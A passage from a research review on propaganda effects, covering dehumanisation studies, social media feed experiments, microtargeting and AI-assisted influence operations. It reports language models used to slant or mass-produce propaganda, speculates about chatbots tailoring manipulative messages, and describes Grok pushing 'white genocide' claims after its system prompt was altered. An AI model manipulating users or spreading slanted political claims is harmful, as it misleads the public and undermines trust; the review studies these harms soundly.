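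On balance, the evidence suggests that dehumanisation is more than strong dislike and is a useful warning sign of support for extreme violence. The evidence that dehumanising language causes violence is weaker. All of Landry and colleagues' studies measured support for violence, and most people who say in a survey that they approve of killing never kill anyone.

### Attempts to humanise a group

If hostile media can make people see a group as less human, sympathetic media might do the reverse. Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri (2023), in *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention That Reduces Dehumanization Towards Muslims*, ran a tournament comparing eight short videos, an article and a reading exercise, which they chose with a Muslim advocacy organisation. Each of the 2,349 non-Muslim Americans who took part saw one of the ten or, in the control group, nothing.

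Only one intervention in the tournament worked, a three-minute video in which young Muslims read out and laughed at hateful comments posted under a news report about a fire at a Muslim preschool. It reduced dehumanisation by 0.25 SD and support for anti-Muslim policies, such as a ban on new mosques, by 0.23 SD. Two other videos were intended to arouse empathy. One told the story of a girl who overcame her fear of public speaking, and the other showed neighbours walking with an elderly woman after someone had harassed her. Neither had a detectable effect on dehumanisation or policy support.

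Picking the best of ten videos tends to exaggerate how good it is, because luck helps decide which comes first. The winning video would have narrowly missed the threshold under the usual correction for ten comparisons. Gallardo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 677 new participants and a shorter version of the video. It again reduced dehumanisation but not support for anti-Muslim policies. Viewers tended to discount the message, perhaps because they took it as a joke.

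A month after the first test, the effect on dehumanisation was 0.10 SD and no longer significant, and the effect on policy support had vanished. The follow-up included only 313 people, too few to tell whether the first effect had faded or was just harder to detect. Opposition to the policies was also high from the start, which left little room for improvement. Even so, the results show that seeing a group as more human need not lead people to treat it better. They also show how poorly experts can predict what will work, since the researchers and the advocacy organisation had thought all ten might work.

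False beliefs may be one reason sympathy fails to change people's views on policy. *Empathy, Dehumanization, and Misperceptions* reports three studies of American attitudes to migrants at the southern border. In the first two, people who felt less empathy for migrants, or saw them as less human, were more likely to support harsh policies and to hold false negative beliefs about migrants. In the third, the researchers tested humanising media and factual corrections, separately and together, and only the combination reduced support for harsh policies.

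Suppose, for example, that a woman watches a film about a migrant child whom officials have taken from his parents. She feels sorry for him but believes that most migrants are violent criminals, so she still supports separating families. A correction alone might not persuade her either, if she has no reason to care what happens to migrants. She may change her mind once she both cares and has accurate information. One experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, especially since showing that two things work only in combination takes a large sample.

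If the explanation is right, a broadcaster could make an audience support cruel treatment of a group by spreading false reports of its crimes, without reducing anyone's capacity for concern. The audience might still feel distressed by a suffering child but believe that harshness was necessary.

Like the trial that paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, all these experiments leave open whether people would watch the material by choice. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that people watched the remorseful soldiers only because they were paid to, and doubt that anyone convinced that a group is subhuman would choose to watch such material. Most participants in the Muslim tournament were Democrats, who were probably easier to reach than people with the most hostile views.

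Conversational AI could in principle tailor its message to each person. For example, it could find and correct the false belief that keeps someone from sympathising with migrants, or invent a crime story that suits their existing fears. Research on AI persuasion has mostly recorded stated beliefs, as Linch noted, and has barely measured effects on empathy. Some experiments have tested whether chatbots can increase charitable donations, but people may give more because they have learned that a charity is effective, without caring more about those it helps. A better test would have people talk to a chatbot about a group they dislike, then separately measure their concern for the group, how much they dehumanise it and how much they sacrifice to help it, and repeat all three measurements a month later.

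## Experiments with social media feeds and targeted messages

In the experiments on hate speech, psychologists chose what people read, whereas large social media platforms use ranking software to select posts for each user many times a day. If the software tends to select hostile posts, it could expose more people to hostility than most propagandists reach, even if nobody at the company intends it.

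### How a feed ranks posts

A platform usually has far more posts available than a user could read. Its software therefore predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, for example by liking, sharing or replying to it. It combines the predictions into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores first. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

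Each P is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is a weight that reflects how much the company values it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's software in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a post for at least two minutes.

Suppose a company ranks posts with a formula that gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10, because replies bring people back. The software predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, for a score of 0.2. For an insult aimed at the user's political party, it predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.52. The insult appears above the photo even though the reply would be furious, because the formula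 gives furious and friendly replies the same weight.

Earlier studies had found that hostile posts get more engagement, but users might have chosen to follow hostile accounts. To separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from that of users' choices, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

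The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility (by 0.24 SD) towards the political side their authors opposed. Users also felt worse about their own political opponents after reading them (by 0.17 SD). They were less keen to see the political tweets the software picked than those in the chronological list. These SDs describe how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet, so they can't be compared directly with a campaign's effects on people's attitudes.

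Asking users what they want to see may be only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what each user said they wanted, overall hostility fell, but almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. They saw about as many attacks on their opponents as before. Ranking the less hostile tweets higher when users wanted them equally worked much better.

### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

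To test whether social media has a lasting effect on how people feel about the other party, researchers have to alter people's feeds for weeks, which is much easier with the platform's help. Meta worked with outside academics on a series of such trials around the 2020 American presidential election. Users volunteered through invitations in their feeds, and three of the trials changed what some of them saw from late September to late December.

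In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking software therefore seems to have promoted uncivil content, as the engagement theory predicts, while limiting some misinformation. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

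A second trial, which Princeton SPIA (2023) says involved about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from their feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

The third trial tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear only from those who agree with them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For some users, the researchers reduced the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. They found no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation (dislike of the other party compared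 with one's own), extremity of views and belief in false claims, or in any of 272 subgroup comparisons.

Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That limit is loose, since 0.12 SD equals more than five years' growth in American affective polarisation. But they measured affective polarisation more precisely than some other outcomes, and could have detected an effect on it as small as about 0.02 SD, or roughly one year's growth.

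One likely reason for the null results is that the trials changed only a small part of what people read and heard about politics. Political content made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed, and people also get political information from television, friends and other websites. Users in the third trial still saw an average of 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the comparison group, and were more likely to engage with the ones they saw.

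The more recent *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found that most users saw little from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods, while a minority saw a lot. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu reports that these sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but that 23% of users received nearly 80% of the total. He adds that the team removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. This cut exposure by about 70% and changed none of ten outcomes on either platform, even among the heaviest consumers, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

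Rizoiu praises the study but points out how small the change was. The typical Facebook participant lost about three posts out of 250 a day. The study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice. Unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. State-run influence operations often rotate their accounts, so they could easily stay below the threshold too.

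### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the trials, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its software to limit false claims about election fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that these changes altered the ordinary feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi's team found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news link views fell by about 24%, starting on election day.

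Guess and colleagues reported that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed contained 100 such posts, the ranked feed contained 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's count by 24%, it would have contained about 78 without them, only 22% fewer than the chronological feed. This is a rough upper estimate of the distortion, because the trial began almost six weeks before the election and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the drop, in which case the distortion would be larger.

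The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally reduces misinformation more than it weakens the null result on attitudes. Whatever the reason, people with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, and their attitudes didn't detectably differ. But because of the emergency changes, every trial from that period ran on a platform with unusually little untrustworthy content. Removing untrustworthy sources might have had more effect in an ordinary year.

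The episode also shows how much outside researchers depend on a platform that can change its software without telling them. The public still doesn't know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what effects they had. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence.

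### Paying people to leave Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Gentzkow and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who did became less polarised on policy, though not clearly less hostile to the other party. They also knew less about the news, like the people who stopped seeing reshared posts.

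A larger trial took place before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one. This time, leaving had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. It did reduce political participation, mainly online. People who left Facebook may also have been less likely to vote for Trump, but the difference did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold.

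The two trials don't necessarily conflict. The 2018 trial was smaller, and the other took place at the end of a bitter presidential race, when opinions may have been harder to change. In both, people lost their friends' photographs, local groups and news along with any hostile posts, so neither trial isolates the effect of the ranking software.

### Experiments on X that found effects

More recent experiments did not need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get, as Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. *Science* published their study in 2025.

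A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others for a week. Comparison groups in each half of the experiment kept their normal feeds. About three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

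The day after the experiment, users who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, and the data are also compatible with effects of less than a fifth of a degree. The hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but there was no detectable effect on these emotions by the end. The experiment measured warmth towards a party, which could fall without people caring less about its supporters' welfare.

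They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the theory about engagement. Ranking by engagement could still have increased hostility on X by showing people more political posts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks. Since 24% of them had been using the chronological feed, the team could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with statistically significant ones in bold.

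| Outcome | Switching ranking on (1,206 users) | Switching ranking off (3,759 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **0.11** | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | **0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **0.12** | 0.01 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on raised the share of users with a negative view of Ukraine's president from 33% to 41%. Users also attached more importance to issues such as immigration and crime. They may have wanted the same things as before but come to believe that crime was a more urgent threat.

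X's ranked feed showed people more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this explains why switching the ranking off had no effect. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found through it, so they keep seeing much of the same material.

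If that is right, the Meta trial of the chronological feed could have found no effect even if Facebook's ranking had changed its users' politics years earlier. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They were also older and better educated, but adjusting for the recorded differences did not remove the asymmetry.

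### Why the results differ from Meta's

Like the Meta teams, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation and no effect from switching a ranked feed off. But they also found evidence that switching one on can change opinions about current events. Such opinions are probably easier to change than feelings about the two parties, which most Americans formed long ago. The effect depended on what X's software promoted in 2023, and might have been different on a platform that promoted other material.

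Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarisation, probably in part because they changed exposure to hostile content much more than the like-minded trial on Facebook did. They recruited people with politics in their feeds, and hostile posts made up about 11% of what these people saw. The extension pushed down an average of 85 such posts a day. In the Facebook trial, uncivil posts made up about 3% of what people saw, and the change removed only one or two a day. The studies' definitions of hostile and uncivil posts differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

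Sample size may matter too. A referee for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) noted in the published reviews that feed experiments usually find effects on attitudes well below 0.1 SD. The referee's example of a relatively large effect was 0.03 to 0.06 SD on affective polarisation, in a trial of 17,635 people. If feelings towards the opposing party have an SD of about 20 degrees, the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found is about 0.1 SD. The true effect is therefore quite likely to be smaller than their estimate, and nobody has tested whether it lasts longer than a day.

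### Matching the message to the person

Fears about microtargeting, or choosing a message for each person, grew after the 2016 American election, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted of targeting voters by personality. The best-known evidence for personality targeting came from commercial advertising. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz et al., 2017) used Facebook likes to infer how extraverted or how open to new experiences people were, then tested advertisements written to suit or clash with those traits. The three campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people, and the matching advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than the clashing ones.

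These percentages describe increases in very rare events. The campaign for a beauty retailer reached about three million people but led to only a few hundred purchases. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software had decided which members of each audience saw an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than the message. Results from selling cosmetics are also a poor guide to whether targeted messages can change people's political views.

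Targeting is worth the trouble only if it persuades people more than sending everyone the message that tests best. Tappin and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested policy advertisements on one group of Americans, used machine learning to predict which would most persuade different people, and tested those predictions on a new group. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting beat the alternatives, including the best single message, by an average of 70% or more. For example, if the best single message moved opinion by two points, targeted messages would move it by at least 3.4.

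That gain is substantial, but it appeared mainly on one of the two policies the researchers tested. Choosing messages by more than one personal characteristic brought no detectable added benefit, which counts against the idea that a campaign needs a detailed psychological profile of each voter. Targeting also had a smaller advantage when the researchers used it to choose which policy to discuss with each person.

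Language models can write a new message for each person instead of picking from a prewritten list. *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4, which used participants' demographic and political information to write them messages on political issues. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than GPT-4's generic ones.

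This result is compatible with the gain Tappin and colleagues found, because their method used data on how real people had responded, while GPT-4 had to predict from a profile what would persuade someone. Today's much more capable models may predict this better, and a chatbot can also adapt to what a person says during a conversation. But the earlier trials of political advertisements found that different kinds of voters responded in similar ways. If that is generally true, even perfect targeting would make messages only slightly more persuasive.

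Targeting may be more useful for finding the right people than for finding the right words, as the Oregon letters on abortion suggest.

### When everyone's feed changes

All these trials compare people who live in the same society, so they miss any effect that the treatment and comparison groups share. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), the defining feature of social media is that users create and distribute content as well as consume it. Someone whose feed makes them angrier may write angrier posts, and people in the comparison group may read them.

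A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a hostile feed raises a user's own hostility by an amount b, and each user also takes on a fraction r of any rise in the average hostility around them. A trial that changes a few thousand feeds in a large country measures only b. If everyone's feed changes, hostility rises by b, then by rb as people react to one another, then by r²b, and so on. The total is:

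b ÷ (1 − r)

None of these trials measures r, and the effect on the whole society depends on it. A direct effect of 0.02 SD, about the smallest that the like-minded trial could have detected, becomes 0.04 SD across the whole society if r is 0.5. If r is 0.9, it becomes 0.2 SD, or nearly ten years of growth in American affective polarisation. If people recoil from the hostility around them, r is negative and the total effect is smaller than the trial's estimate.

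Ranking software can also change what people post. A politician who learns that insults spread further may write more of them, and followers with a chronological feed will see them too. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison misses this effect, and that the software also influences which accounts people follow. Similarly, participants in Meta's chronological trial continued to see posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked.

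Effects on society could therefore be much larger than the trials suggest, but there is some evidence against a simple version of this theory. Boxell and colleagues (2017) found that between 1996 and 2012, American polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Polarisation has also risen in some countries and fallen in others while social media spread through all of them. But the American data end before Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and people who never go online can still hear from politicians and television hosts who do.

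Comparing whole communities, as the studies of Fox News compared towns, would capture more of this mutual influence. But by 2020, about 231 million American adults were using Facebook every month, so there were few communities without it left to compare.

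## Records of influence operations that were actually run

Researchers who run feed trials know what they changed and for whom. Governments and their contractors also try to change what people see online, but they don't ask for consent and rarely publish results, so outsiders have to piece together what happened. News reports often confuse three measures of these operations: output (what the operators produce), reach (how many real people see it) and effect (how much it changes those people). For example, a company could publish 10,000 posts a week that get hardly any views except from its own fake accounts, or plant one story that a million people read but nobody believes.

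### Where the records come from

Much of the recent evidence comes from takedown reports, which technology companies publish after closing the accounts behind an operation. The companies can see data that outsiders can't, such as users' chatbot prompts, but each company sees mainly its own service and chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform.

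Leaked documents can reveal plans and methods, but they usually come from a single office, and staff have reasons to exaggerate their success to their superiors. Court filings concentrate on identities, money and intent because prosecutors have to prove a crime. The 2018 US indictment of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind the best-known operation of this kind, put the wider project's monthly budget at more than $1.25 million in September 2016, but prosecutors did not have to show that the operation changed any votes.

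Exposure data, which record what appeared in real people's feeds, are the best evidence on reach, but they depend on a list of known fake accounts. If the list misses an account, researchers treat it as an ordinary user and may count the people who saw its posts as unexposed.

All these sources leave out operations that nobody detected, and probably many that failed without attracting attention. These gaps could make the success rate look higher or lower than it is, and nobody knows which. Suppose that 100 operations run in a year and ten of them reach a large audience. Success attracts journalists, so investigators might find half of the ten but only a fifth of the other 90. They would then report 23 operations, with a success rate of 22% instead of the true 10%. But if the successful operators are also better at hiding, investigators might find only one of the ten and still a fifth of the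 rest, and the apparent success rate would be about 5%.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The Internet Research Agency's output in 2016 was large for its time. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the peak and posted them across 470 pages, accounts and groups. The figure usually given for its reach, 126 million, is the number of Facebook users who could have seen at least one post over two years.

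In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the November election. They measured exposure by collecting the posts that appeared in each person's timeline between the surveys, but they couldn't tell which posts people read.

An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their timelines. But 1% of the users in the study accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's timeline contained none. Most of the posts appeared because someone the user followed had retweeted them. Strong Republicans saw about nine times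 as many as Democrats and independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

Eady and colleagues then tested whether people who saw more of the posts changed their views more between the two surveys. The researchers asked about eight policies, including a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims travelling to the United States, and about how far apart the candidates stood. They found no meaningful relationship for any of these. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD, a looser limit than the 0.12 SD in the Facebook trial of like-minded sources.

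Their best estimate is that the exposure lowered Trump's support among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. These figures apply only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, so even the largest gain in that range would come to about 0.16 points across the whole electorate. That would shift the margin between the candidates by about 0.33 points, because each switched vote leaves one and joins the other. Clinton's narrowest path to victory required Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Trump won the last two by more than 0.7 points each. So the Twitter posts very probably didn't decide the election, assuming they were no more effective in those states than elsewhere and didn't influence people who weren't on Twitter.

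The study is observational, and the people who saw many Russian posts were unusual. Following the same people over time controls for fixed differences between them, but heavy users of partisan Twitter could still have been changing for other reasons. The result is also little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters, because exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. The study leaves out Facebook and the Russian hacking of Democratic emails, which generated far more news coverage than the tweets. The operation may also have done some of its damage indirectly, if the long public argument about interference made Americans trust their elections less.

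Bail and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from data on about 1,200 American Twitter users. They found no substantial change in political attitudes or behaviour among people who had interacted with the Russian accounts, for example by liking or sharing their posts. Eady and colleagues point out that the data covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The result is still a useful check on the study of exposure, because people who interact with an account have probably noticed it, whereas exposure would include many posts that people scrolled past.

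### Posts that change the subject

The Russian operation took sides in arguments. King, Pan and Roberts tested whether the people whom the Chinese government pays or instructs to post online did the same by attacking its critics, as many observers assumed. Their paper, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), used leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district, Zhanggong, to identify 43,757 posts by government workers pretending to be ordinary citizens.

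Most of the posts praised the country, its history or the Communist Party, and hardly any argued with anyone. They came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear protests. King, Pan and Roberts conclude that the aim was to distract people from subjects that might lead them to protest. Hate radio in Rwanda may have done roughly the reverse, since a broadcast could lead people to expect that others would act with them.

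"How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument" estimates that the government produces about 448 million of these posts a year. The figure is rough because it is scaled up from a single district. The study did not measure how many people read the posts or whether readers lost interest in protesting. If distraction works, surveys of beliefs would probably miss it, because a reader who spends the evening reading about patriotic anniversaries instead of a local land seizure may believe and want the same things as before.

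### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

Distraction by volume requires a lot of writing, which language models can produce with little effort. The clearest before-and-after evidence of how this affects a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Its operators planted invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, among large amounts of ordinary news that made the site look real.

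Until September 2023, the operators filled the site by copying articles word for word from a few partisan outlets. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The date is known because they sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats in a negative light. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

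Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had dropped just before the change, so they used the site's busier months as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. The site also drew on a wider range of sources, including Russian state media in translation and mainstream outlets whose articles had lacked the desired slant. It published more about guns and crime, even after the researchers adjusted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

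The main measure of variety also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45, but it reflects how many topics each article mixes. A site could cover more subjects without mixing more of them in each article, so the wider range of sources is better evidence of variety.

To find out whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way. The operators got more than twice the output with no detectable loss of persuasiveness, using a model far weaker than today's. Other things, such as the number of staff, may also have changed that month.

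One of the site's stories, which falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and some members of Congress repeated it. But the operators had prepared that story carefully and used the rewritten news mostly as camouflage. Nobody has shown that the rewritten articles helped the story spread. The survey doesn't show whether they did, because Wack and colleagues paid people to read the articles.

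### How far AI-assisted operations have reached

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more content and translate it better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. Without a credible way to put content in front of people, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across" (Michigan Public, 2024).

Nimmo had earlier devised the Breakout Scale, which investigators use to grade how far an operation has spread, from 1 to 6. OpenAI published its first five cases in May 2024, and none scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed one operation at the low end of Category 3 in August 2026. The company gave its first Category 5 rating in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI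 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table paraphrases the categories.

| Category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and real users don't spread the content | Accounts on X posing as Latinos, whose typical posts got 150–350 views and no likes (OpenAI) |
| 2 | Several platforms without spread, or one platform with it | An Iranian operation whose X account had 157 followers (OpenAI) |
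| 3 | Real users on several platforms pick it up | Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank, with Telegram channels of 10,000–20,000 followers each (OpenAI) |
| 4 | Established media carry it | Iranian articles under invented bylines (Bot Mutiny) |
| 5 | A politician or other public figure amplifies it | A Russian operation in Latin America (Bot Mutiny) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None that OpenAI has reported |

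NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators in the Category 5 case said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from the country.

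Almost none of this depended on AI. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI seldom saw them use it to create campaign material, though they did use it to produce some forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which is a good reason to distrust any account of an operation that relies on the operation's own paperwork.

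AI mattered more in the Iranian case. The operators invented seven journalists, polished long articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write so convincingly a few years ago. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, but without editors to distribute them, these drew few views or replies and were rated only a 2.

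Some of the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) tried a similar shortcut. They posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States, so they needed to win over one person instead of building an audience.

The grades are useful for comparing operations, but they describe how content travels and don't measure its effect or even how many people read it. One politician's remark can raise an operation to Category 5 when few people have heard of it. A channel with a million devoted subscribers could stay at Category 1 if nobody outside it repeats what it says, even though the channel seems more likely to change someone's mind.

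Even the evidence on reach takes judgement to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI rated Stop News, a Russian operation, a 3, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI looked again in August 2025, the main X account of the operation's African brand had 172 followers. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. In another case, an account had 17,000 followers, but it had posted for three days in 2014 and then stopped for about ten years. OpenAI suspected that the operators had taken it over from somebody else.

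OpenAI is also an interested party. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably from China, that blamed new AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI needs those data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with a foreign government. The company did say it had found no evidence of meaningful spread and that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. Outsiders can't check much of this, because only OpenAI has the prompts.

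The company also has a limited view of these operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. A refusal doesn't stop the person from using another model. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers leaves no record with an AI company, and careful operators have good reason to do this. The takedown reports may therefore overrepresent careless operators.

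Google's reports are consistent with OpenAI's. In February 2026, Google reported that it had not seen influence operators achieve any breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. That phrase refers to the output of hackers as well as propagandists.

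### Influence in the open

Covert operators struggle to find an audience partly because they have to hide who they are, whereas a company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot) without authorisation and in violation of its policies. It then published the prompts so outsiders could inspect them.

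The chatbot produced a large number of replies over several hours. It is unclear how many people read them, and nobody seems to have measured whether they changed anyone's views. They probably persuaded few people, since they were so out of place that users noticed almost at once. But the episode shows that one edit can change what a chatbot tells a great many users, without fake accounts or the need to find an audience. The change might have lasted much longer if it had affected only answers about South Africa.

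Political campaigns can pay for their audience, and some now use AI to make their advertisements. In the earlier trials, a campaign advertisement shifted voting intentions by less than a point on average, and replacing stock footage with generated footage is unlikely to change that effect much. A convincing deepfake, such as a video of a speech the candidate never gave, could have a larger effect because it gives voters false evidence about what the candidate has said.

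### Sympathy for the targets

Many of these operations attacked a group or a country, and some seem to have been meant to make people care less about it. The central claim of Assouline's essay *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2024) is that foreign influence does its real harm by distorting feelings, whether or not the content is true. One of Assouline's examples is a Chinese operation in 2019 that portrayed protesters in Hong Kong as violent to reduce support for them abroad. This is a plausible account of what the operators wanted, but Assouline doesn't measure how foreigners felt about the protesters before and after the operation.

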